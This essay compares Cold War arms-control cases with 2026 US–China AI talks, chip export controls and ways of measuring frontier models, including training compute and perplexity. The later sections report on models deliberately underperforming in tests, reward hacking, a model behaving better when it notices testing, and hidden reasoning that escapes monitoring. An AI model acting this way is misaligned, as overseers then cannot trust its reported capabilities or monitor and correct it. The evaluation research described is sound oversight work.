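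The 1963 test ban treaty counts as a wedge strategy only if it was at least partly an attempt to divide China from the Soviet Union. The evidence that it was is suggestive. Burr (2010), in *The Test Ban Challenge*, shows that American officials since Eisenhower had seen a test ban as vital for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Early on, they also wanted to limit Soviet progress and reduce radioactive fallout. China became a particular worry under Kennedy. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, report that during the final negotiations Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

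These instructions show that Kennedy wanted to stop the Chinese bomb and hoped for Soviet help, but not that he wanted the treaty in order to split the two communist powers. The historian Gordon Chang argued in *JFK, China, and the Bomb* (1988) that the administration also used the test ban to widen the split. This inference is reasonable, since officials knew that Beijing hated the idea of a ban. But Kennedy also had strong reasons to want the treaty for its own sake, including public fear of fallout.

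The quarrel between China and the Soviet Union began before the test ban treaty. The Soviet Union withdrew its promise to give China a sample bomb in 1959, and its advisers left the following year. The Office of the Historian's estimate of September 1961 says that China had almost certainly pressed Moscow not to agree to a test ban, and that Moscow had used the moratorium as one of its excuses for not helping China with nuclear weapons. In this case, the Soviets were using the test talks to manage an ally.

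The test ban treaty probably made the split between China and the Soviet Union harder to repair. In July 1963 Soviet officials were negotiating in Moscow with a Chinese delegation and, separately, with the Americans and the British. The talks with China failed, and within days the Soviets had agreed to the test ban. More than a hundred countries signed it over the following months, which left China isolated. But the treaty did not stop China from exploding its first nuclear bomb in October 1964.

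A limit that the leading states can accept may therefore divide countries even if it applies to all of them equally. China Daily's complaint about Amodei's plan resembles Beijing's in 1963. Beijing's complaint had some merit, but the treaty also ended American and Soviet testing in the atmosphere, which benefited everyone, including the Chinese.

### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, people in the same government wanted different things. The Tsar hoped for peace, Kuropatkin wanted to avoid buying guns, and Witte may have been opposing his colleagues. Nixon's arms control officials wanted to restrain missile defence, while Laird and Packard wanted to gain time for it. It is therefore better to ask which officials support the talks and what each expects to gain than to ask whether the state is sincere, which can be misleading.

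The limits that states did agree on also left some activities unrestricted, and states looked for an advantage there. The missile treaty allowed research, the moratorium allowed preparations, and the test ban allowed underground explosions. The biological weapons convention formally allowed very little, but it had no inspectors, so the Soviets could ignore it. Anyone assessing an AI agreement could usefully ask what it leaves unrestricted or unmonitored, and who is best placed to exploit those gaps. Gaps don't prove bad intent, because no agreement can cover everything and the parties may only be able to verify a narrow one.

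McDonnell reaches a related conclusion from three attempts at nuclear cooperation, including the moratorium. Great powers are more likely to keep cooperating when neither side expects to gain ground on the other, when leaders take a long view, and when cheating is hard to hide. All three conditions had weakened by 1961. But cheating doesn't always prevent later agreements. Egel and Vaynman note that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles, although Moscow had not yet resolved its earlier breaches.

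These cases do not show how common such conduct is. They are well known because they illustrate delay, deception or division, and a historian could find five good examples whether 5% of arms talks were like this or 80%. McDonnell deliberately chose a mixture of successes and failures, which is a sensible way to learn how talks succeed or fail. But his three cases all come from the early Cold War and involve the United States, and they cannot show how often states use talks this way. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of all arms talks, including the unremarkable ones, and a way of judging motives that did not depend on how the talks ended. Min did something similar for wartime negotiations by recording whether outsiders had pushed for them.

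Even a complete list would rest on uneven evidence. The United States has released many of its internal papers, but Maurer notes that historians have few Soviet documents, so American scheming is easier to prove than Soviet motives, which often have to be inferred. Historians can also count only the secret breaches that came to light. For example, an accident, defectors and the collapse of the Soviet Union exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

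## What do the United States and China seek from AI talks?

Outsiders have only limited evidence of what the United States and China want from their AI talks: a few short official statements, remarks to reporters, and what each government did about computer chips during the talks. They have no internal records like the memoranda in which Laird and Kuropatkin set out what they wanted, which historians can now read.

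### What the two governments have agreed

China attended the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and signed its declaration. In May 2024, the United States and China held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva. The talks produced no joint statement and apparently did not cover decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

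That November in Lima, President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping reached the first agreement of substance, affirming that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A White House statement and China's official summary both reported it. China had never made such a statement before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). But the promise was easy to make, since nothing suggests that either government was planning to let an AI model decide, and neither can check whether the other is keeping it.

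After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the same two results in *Urgent* (2026), so they are the best-supported part of the record. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua continued to call it artificial intelligence. The name hardly matters, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about agreements that only one side reports.

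The main result of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, should be read with the same caution. The following day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said the promise covered any "major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first version of the promise but perhaps not the second.

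Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That aim is broader and much vaguer than the promise to keep humans in charge of military AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the military promise would work or who would monitor it. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

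None of these agreements limits how capable a model either country may build. After the Washington summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

### Why chips come into every proposal

Developers need advanced chips to train models, run them for customers and test new ideas. American companies design the best ones, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China through export controls. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment. They apply to some foreign companies too, which drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

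The United States has since both eased and tightened the rules. The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, but Nvidia had resumed shipments by July. The administration then eased the rules further, partly because Huang lobbied for it, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). By November 2026 China could buy the more powerful H200 under licence. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

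Chips affect what a slowdown would mean for each country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American and Chinese models both improve by 10 points a month and that China is 60 points behind. Suppose also that chip controls slow Chinese progress by a fifth, and that an agreed slowdown halves both countries' speed.

| Arrangement | US speed (points a month) | Chinese speed (points a month) | Gap after a year (points) | Time China would need to cover that gap |
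|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 60 | 6 months |
| Slowdown only | 5 | 5 | 60 | 12 months |
| Controls only | 10 | 8 | 84 | 10.5 months |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 72 | 18 months |

A mutual slowdown would preserve the capability gap between the United States and China, but China would take longer to reach the current American level. Export controls widen the gap with or without a slowdown. If the controls will stay anyway, a slowdown would leave China less far behind in capability after a year than it would otherwise be, but more months behind. Beijing might therefore accept a slowdown under controls if it mainly feared the difference in power, and reject it if it mainly feared a long American head start.

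An agreement could instead hold both countries to the same speed, say 4 points a month. The controls would not widen the gap while the agreement lasted, but they would still matter if it collapsed, because the country with more chips could accelerate faster. China would have to trust the United States not to exploit this advantage.

Sources disagree about how much the controls slow China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites an analysis finding that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay points to the strong models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built despite the controls. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers stay close by exploiting loopholes and by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. If Anthropic is right, closing the loopholes would widen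 the gap considerably. The success of Chinese models cannot settle the dispute, because nobody knows how good they would be with unlimited chips.

### Seeking cooperation while keeping the controls

Anthropic wants Washington to tighten its controls and to hold safety talks with Chinese experts. It argues in a paper that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. The United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened its controls and stopped distillation, and Anthropic thinks the talks would go best if it had that lead.

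Amodei had made a similar argument at Davos in January 2026. He said the United States could not slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that selling them chips left less time to understand it. On this view, export controls are a safety measure because a country with a long lead has time to stop and fix problems. Tarun Chhabra, who testified for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

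Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". In the same plan, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

Beijing responded with hostility to the essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, observes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal essay as White House policy. The state-run Global Times went further and accused Amodei of trying to shut China out of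 AI governance, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if the United States wants China's help with safety while denying it advanced computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Anthropic explains why the United States could slow down without falling behind if it had a long lead, but explains less well why China would agree to stay behind. The plan offers China little, so its best reason to agree would be its own fear of the technology.

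The United States and China have reached modest agreements despite the controls. Xi complained about the controls at Lima, in the meeting that produced the statement on nuclear weapons. Within two weeks of the attacks on Amodei's essay, China agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new restrictions. But none of those agreements required China to accept a disadvantage, as a slowdown might while the controls are in place.

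Washington could offer to relax some export controls in return for safety measures it could verify. It has already traded controls for other concessions. In October 2025 it suspended for a year an extension of its technology controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, while China suspended its own controls on rare earths, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*. Anthropic wants the controls tightened, which would mean giving up this leverage. It would presumably reply that China could break a promise much faster than anyone could recover exported chips.

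### What Americans suspect of China

The first American suspicion is that China would use safety talks to weaken export controls. The topics Chinese officials choose to discuss lend this some support. In Lima, Xi spent considerable time on technology and criticized the "small yard, high fences" policy, a reference to the controls.

Before the talks in September 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV published two principles for discussing AI with the United States, which observers widely took as China's conditions. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes them at length. The first was to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". China could later use that distinction to argue that chip controls are a matter of competition, but this is an inference, and neither principle included a demand to end the controls.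 Bessent has also reported that China has ordered few H200 chips, which he attributed to its efforts to build its own. This is weak evidence against the idea that Beijing's main aim is to buy American chips, though it may simply want better ones than the H200.

The second suspicion is that China wants the United States to slow down while it catches up. After the Washington summit Trump complained that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", though CBS News's report does not make clear whether "they" meant China or people calling for a slowdown. US security agencies had accused Chinese developers that month of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If the accusation is true, it shows that Chinese companies are trying hard to catch up, but it is not evidence that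 their government wants talks for that purpose.

Trump has also said that fear of AI serves China. On 14 September he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (RedState's *Trump*, 2026). In a call to Huang the same day, he said that critics of AI were playing into the hands of opponents who "could also be China" (Financial Express' *Fear plays into China’s hands*, 2026). Trump presented no evidence that China was behind the warnings, and a warning that helps China could still be correct. His argument that a slowdown would squander the American lead, which Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) also reports, is more plausible. It would be true if the United States slowed down alone, but Amodei and the staff who signed the petition wanted other countries to join.

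Before the summit, Trump described China as unwilling to slow AI down. He said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy* reports him saying that Xi had announced China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". Xi was more cautious in his own public remarks at the White House, where he called for AI to stay under human control.

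Chinese officials seem worried about AI's risks. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models could find software flaws on a large scale and carry out complex hacking, putting China's infrastructure at risk. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party probably fears a careless American company more than its own developers, because an AI model that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule. This is an inference about private beliefs, but if it is right, China has a selfish reason to want a real agreement. Chen's warning was about American models, however, so it could also reflect a wish to restrain only the Americans.

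In September, Bessent gave a different reason for rejecting a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Chinese leaders could make the same prediction about the United States. The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials ask their Chinese counterparts whether they were open to ways of pacing AI.

### What China suspects of the United States

China suspects that the United States talks about safety in order to hold China back. In January 2025, its foreign ministry accused Washington of misusing export controls to "maliciously suppress China", according to Xinhua's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against U.S. AI restrictions*. The aim of holding China back is hardly a secret. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States "must stay ahead", and Anthropic's paper is about how to do so.

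But the charge that safety is a pretext fits the Trump administration poorly. The administration has called fear of AI a hoax, which a government that wanted to use that fear against China would be unlikely to do. It has also imposed its strictest release restrictions on American models, withdrawing Anthropic's for weeks and delaying OpenAI's, while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its testing framework.

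The charge that safety is a pretext fits Anthropic better, because Anthropic does link safety with keeping China behind. It also competes with Chinese open models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in the Global Times. But Anthropic openly says that it wants democracies to lead, whereas a pretext would conceal that aim. It fears that the Communist Party would use advanced AI for surveillance, repression and military power. Someone who believed that would favour the controls even without a financial motive. Anthropic has also given up some business by barring companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based, from using its models, although this also protects it from distillation.

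The United States and China could each misread the other's intentions and make the danger worse. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country takes a step to defend itself and others see it as aggression. Chip controls meant to prevent repression or buy time for safety can look to Beijing like an attempt to cripple China's economy. China might then speed up its own chip and AI programmes, which Americans could take as proof that the controls were justified. Either government's fears could still be well founded, but the security dilemma makes hostile behaviour weak evidence of what a government originally wanted.

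### Rival forums

China has spent several years promoting international bodies in which it would have a leading role. It proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative and sponsored a United Nations resolution on helping countries develop AI skills. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI organisation, and the Chinese foreign ministry offered to host it in Shanghai, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2025). Li warned that AI must not become an "exclusive game" for a few countries or companies. President Xi Jinping has since launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, where he promoted open models and said that AI must always remain under human control.

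The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". He instead offered countries American technology, with financing, technical volunteers and a role for their own leading AI companies, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The administration also runs Pax Silica, an international initiative on AI supply chains.

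Amodei's plan would add a third kind of forum, initially only for democracies. He wrote that the plan's steps need not happen strictly in order, which partly answers the complaint that China would join after others had written the rules. But he also wanted democracies to keep their lead, so China would still have less influence over the terms.

So far, third countries seem to be avoiding a choice between the United States and China. Representatives of more than 30 countries, including the US allies Germany and South Korea, attended China's discussion of the new organisation in 2025, though attending is much less of a commitment than joining. At the summit in India, the United States and China both signed the New Delhi Declaration, along with more than 80 other countries, although the United States had refused to sign the declaration at the previous summit in Paris. The New Delhi Declaration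 is not binding and favours "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk, so countries with opposite views on global governance could sign it without giving anything up.

Both powers are offering other countries rewards, which Crawford's work on wedge strategies suggests is the more effective way to win over a rival's friends. China offers poorer countries free models and promises them a say in the rules, while the United States offers better technology. Each wants those countries to rely on it, but a country can use American chips and still attend meetings in Shanghai. The export controls have been more divisive than the forums because they require other countries to restrict their own companies' sales. The forums would divide countries more if either power denied its technology to countries that joined the other's organisation.

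Bargaining power may also explain each government's choice of forum. In bilateral talks, the United States can use its lead in chips directly, while China has more to gain from a large organisation in which many other members want access to AI. Each government could also sincerely believe that its preferred forum works better.

### How a serious negotiator would behave

Outsiders can learn little from a government's statements that humans should stay in control, because a government that only wanted to delay or divide its rival would say the same. Reuters reported before the September talks that the United States had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. That could help, but it would require very little of either government, and neither could verify that the other was following through.

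An offer is stronger evidence of a country's sincerity when it would limit that country first. American developers are ahead, so they would reach a capability ceiling first, and an American proposal for a low ceiling would be hard to dismiss as an attempt to hold China back. For China, the equivalent might be a promise not to release the weights of models above a certain danger level. Chinese companies rely on open models to compete abroad, so much of the burden would fall on them. If China proposed a ceiling or the United States proposed restrictions on open models, the offer might still be worth accepting, but it would be much weaker evidence of sincerity.

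Similarly, CCTV's second principle was that the United States must first prove that the rules are "equally effective against its own companies", including through public disclosure and third-party audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this condition, citing its restrictions on American models, an Illinois law on audits, and investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general. That seems generous, because the audits do not begin until January 2028 and the federal testing framework is still secret. China should face the same test. Anthropic's paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

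A serious negotiator would also prepare for inspections before a treaty exists. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. It notes that earlier inspection systems took decades to build. The think tank IFP recommends using the US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. This would not commit either country to slow down, but a government that kept postponing even the technical work would give the other good reason to doubt that it was serious. Refusing a particular inspection is weaker evidence, because access can expose real secrets.

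The September summit made limited progress by this standard. The two governments clearly delivered one of the five results the Center for American Progress had suggested, the incident channel. They partly delivered another by setting up a dialogue and a date for the next round, though they did not say it would cover pacing. They announced no shared definition of a genuine security threat and no commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and they issued separate statements about the summit.

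The incident channel may be the first practical test of both governments. Similar channels between the two countries have a mixed history, and a government could use this one only to complain about the other country's models. It would be a better sign if the United States briefed China on the technical details of the Hugging Face attack and answered questions, as the Center for American Progress proposed, or if China promptly reported a Chinese model's escape that nobody else had noticed.

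## How well can outsiders judge an AI developer's capabilities?

To agree on slowing AI down, companies or governments need to know roughly how capable each other's models are. Claims about who is ahead, such as the common one that China trails the United States by months, have to rest largely on released models. Unreleased models matter more to the fears behind the 2026 proposals because developers use them to build the next ones.

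### What outsiders can see

Frontier developers need vast numbers of chips, and the data centres that house them can use as much electricity as a city. Outsiders can estimate the size of these data centres from company accounts, planning documents and satellite photographs. The estimates give a rough ceiling on a developer's computing power, but a photograph doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model, serving customers or testing research ideas.

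Anyone with access to a released model can test it, but the results are often imprecise. A common measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. Tests also become less useful over time. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, once a standard test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their scores.

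A model may also do better on tests than on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam made little use of Anthropic's data because the company had released less detail.

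### What developers can hide

In December 2026 Anthropic published rare data on its unreleased models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports measurements going back to the first Claude, including scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 and an internal model from November scored 186.3, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心. That gap of 6.9 points is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, so an outsider who judged Anthropic by its released models would have underestimated its capabilities by more than that upgrade.

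Leaving out internal models can also distort estimates of how fast AI is improving. METR estimates that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump in April 2026, but that the internal models rule this out. nostalgebraist replies in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread running since 2024, that the change was visible in public scores from late 2025.

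nostalgebraist also doubts that AI's help with research caused it. The best score on the public index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. On nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI's models drove that change, and Anthropic got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year or more later. A late boost of this kind would be much less alarming than AI that speeds up its own development. METR examined data that could help to settle the question, but the published report leaves out its analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

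Outsiders know even less about how developers use AI internally. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work and took part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Anthropic also reported that safety work used 6% of its research computing power in one week of July. These figures are useful, but Anthropic chose which week to measure and decided what counted as leading and as safety work.

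Finally, a test result depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Apollo Research made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, because better tools and prompts can raise the score of an unchanged model. Extra computing power can do the same. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI. Getting that score took about 100 times as much computing power as the o3 released in April 2025 used on the same test. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* concludes that the two were probably different models, and that OpenAI had not lied but had found it convenient to reuse the name.

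A developer that wanted to look weaker could make less effort, and a model might also underperform on purpose. METR checked for both when it tested GPT-5. An automated review of the model's written reasoning suggested that it was not underperforming on purpose. But according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR's confidence in the measurements also depended on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, so METR had to trust OpenAI for part of the result.

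### Why training compute is a weakening guide

Lawmakers wanted a measure harder to dispute than a test score, so they chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they also set a revenue threshold for developers.

In his December post, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. Many used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that outsiders had often overestimated the company's training compute. Laws that use 10^26 operations as a threshold could therefore miss some of the world's most capable models, although a developer that has trained even one model above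 the threshold may still have duties under them.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and co-authors, December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, less than 3% of the original figure.

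Anthropic wants lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25. This tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, or about 25 months if it improves threefold a year. A lower threshold also covers more models that pose little danger, which is one reason Anthropic combines it with tests of revenue and spending.

Industry averages can also hide large differences between companies. The startup Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of roughly $500,000. Its claim covers only the first stage of training, and Magic has an interest in impressing investors. But if the claim is even roughly right, two models of similar quality can differ greatly in training compute.

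Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. Outsiders who count a company's chips therefore learn something about whether it could compete at the frontier, but much less about how capable its best model is. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single model, even if it placed no limits on its own research.

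### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity measures the quality of a model after pretraining instead of the resources that went into it. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

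log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model. Pachocki associates small drops in log-perplexity with large gains in capability, writing that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at around 0.76 and that he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

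He argues that the measure tracks general ability and stays informative after older tests stop being useful. It may also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for. But he concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which value. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities rather than against a specific danger known to appear at that value. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) raises a further doubt, that perplexity and mathematical ability may have improved together without the first causing much of the second.

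OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code. This reduces the risk that a model scores well by remembering test text it saw during training. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI staff calling the company's codebase a very good test because they know it "is not out there". Because the code is private, outsiders cannot repeat the measurement or check whether the code is a fair sample. OpenAI has also admitted that the amount of test data is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the resulting curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

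Comparing developers is harder still. Splitting text into smaller tokens makes each token easier to predict, which lowers the loss per token even if the model is no better. Anthropic's figures run from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.225 for the unreleased November model, but the company uses its own data and units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights. Anthropic's lower numbers therefore don't show that its models are better.

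Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's code and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Other companies could not easily do this, because Microsoft already had access to the code and splits text into tokens the same way OpenAI does. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring loss per byte of text, which would allow comparisons between models that split text differently. Developers would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

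### What the acceleration means

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the released models in OpenAI's figures for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

If the faster rate lasts, OpenAI would go from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70, the upper end of Pachocki's range, within about two and a half months, and to 0.68, the lower end, about a month and a half after that. At the old rate, it would take almost a year and a half to reach 0.70.

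The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the jump has a fairly ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it had not been able to use. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only a smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. A company catching up on a backlog should eventually slow down again, whereas one whose models increasingly design their successors might not. The published data points fit either explanation, and a few more months of data from several developers would help more than fitting new trend lines to the existing points.

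### The dispute over a limit

Kaplan values loss as a research tool but objects to using it as a limit. His most convincing point is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He illustrates this with OpenAI's own models, scored on Anthropic's index, as 机器之心 reports:

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
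| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had the same loss, even though their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Pachocki had already acknowledged this weakness, and OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, so the objection applies mainly to a limit based on perplexity alone.

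Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change how training ends, add other training goals or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these changes has to harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. He argues that a developer that wanted a low score on capability tests would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

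This is true of released models but less so of unreleased ones, because no customers depend on their performance. A developer could test such a model with poor tools and little effort, report a low score and still use the model at full strength in its own research. Anthropic's preferred index is also no easier for outsiders to check than OpenAI's code. Most of its hundreds of tests are internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*.

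His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores, and Anthropic runs thousands of training environments where this could happen. He points out that the larger of four recent Claude models misbehaved less in automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was in a test, so it may have behaved better because it thought someone was watching. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

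OpenAI worries more about the opposite danger. Models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has strong evidence about which danger is greater. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability tests, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, embedded evaluators and a waiting period before internal use.

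### Whom each measure would favour

| What a limit measures | Who could go furthest before reaching it |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers with the most efficient training methods |
| Perplexity | Developers that get more of their capability from reinforcement learning |
| Capability tests | Developers whose models are strong in areas the tests miss, or who test them half-heartedly |

According to Kaplan, Anthropic trains efficiently, so it would do well under a compute limit. But it published the figures that undermine such a limit, and it has asked for a lower threshold that would cover more of its models. This is evidence that it doesn't simply pick whatever measure suits it.

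Anthropic's objection to a perplexity limit fits its own interests more closely. If Anthropic believes that larger pretrained models are both better and safer, a limit on pretraining would block the route it prefers. But capability tests could also restrain Anthropic first, since Fable 5.2 is three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Anthropic's own index. Anthropic probably widened that gap by testing Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public versions.

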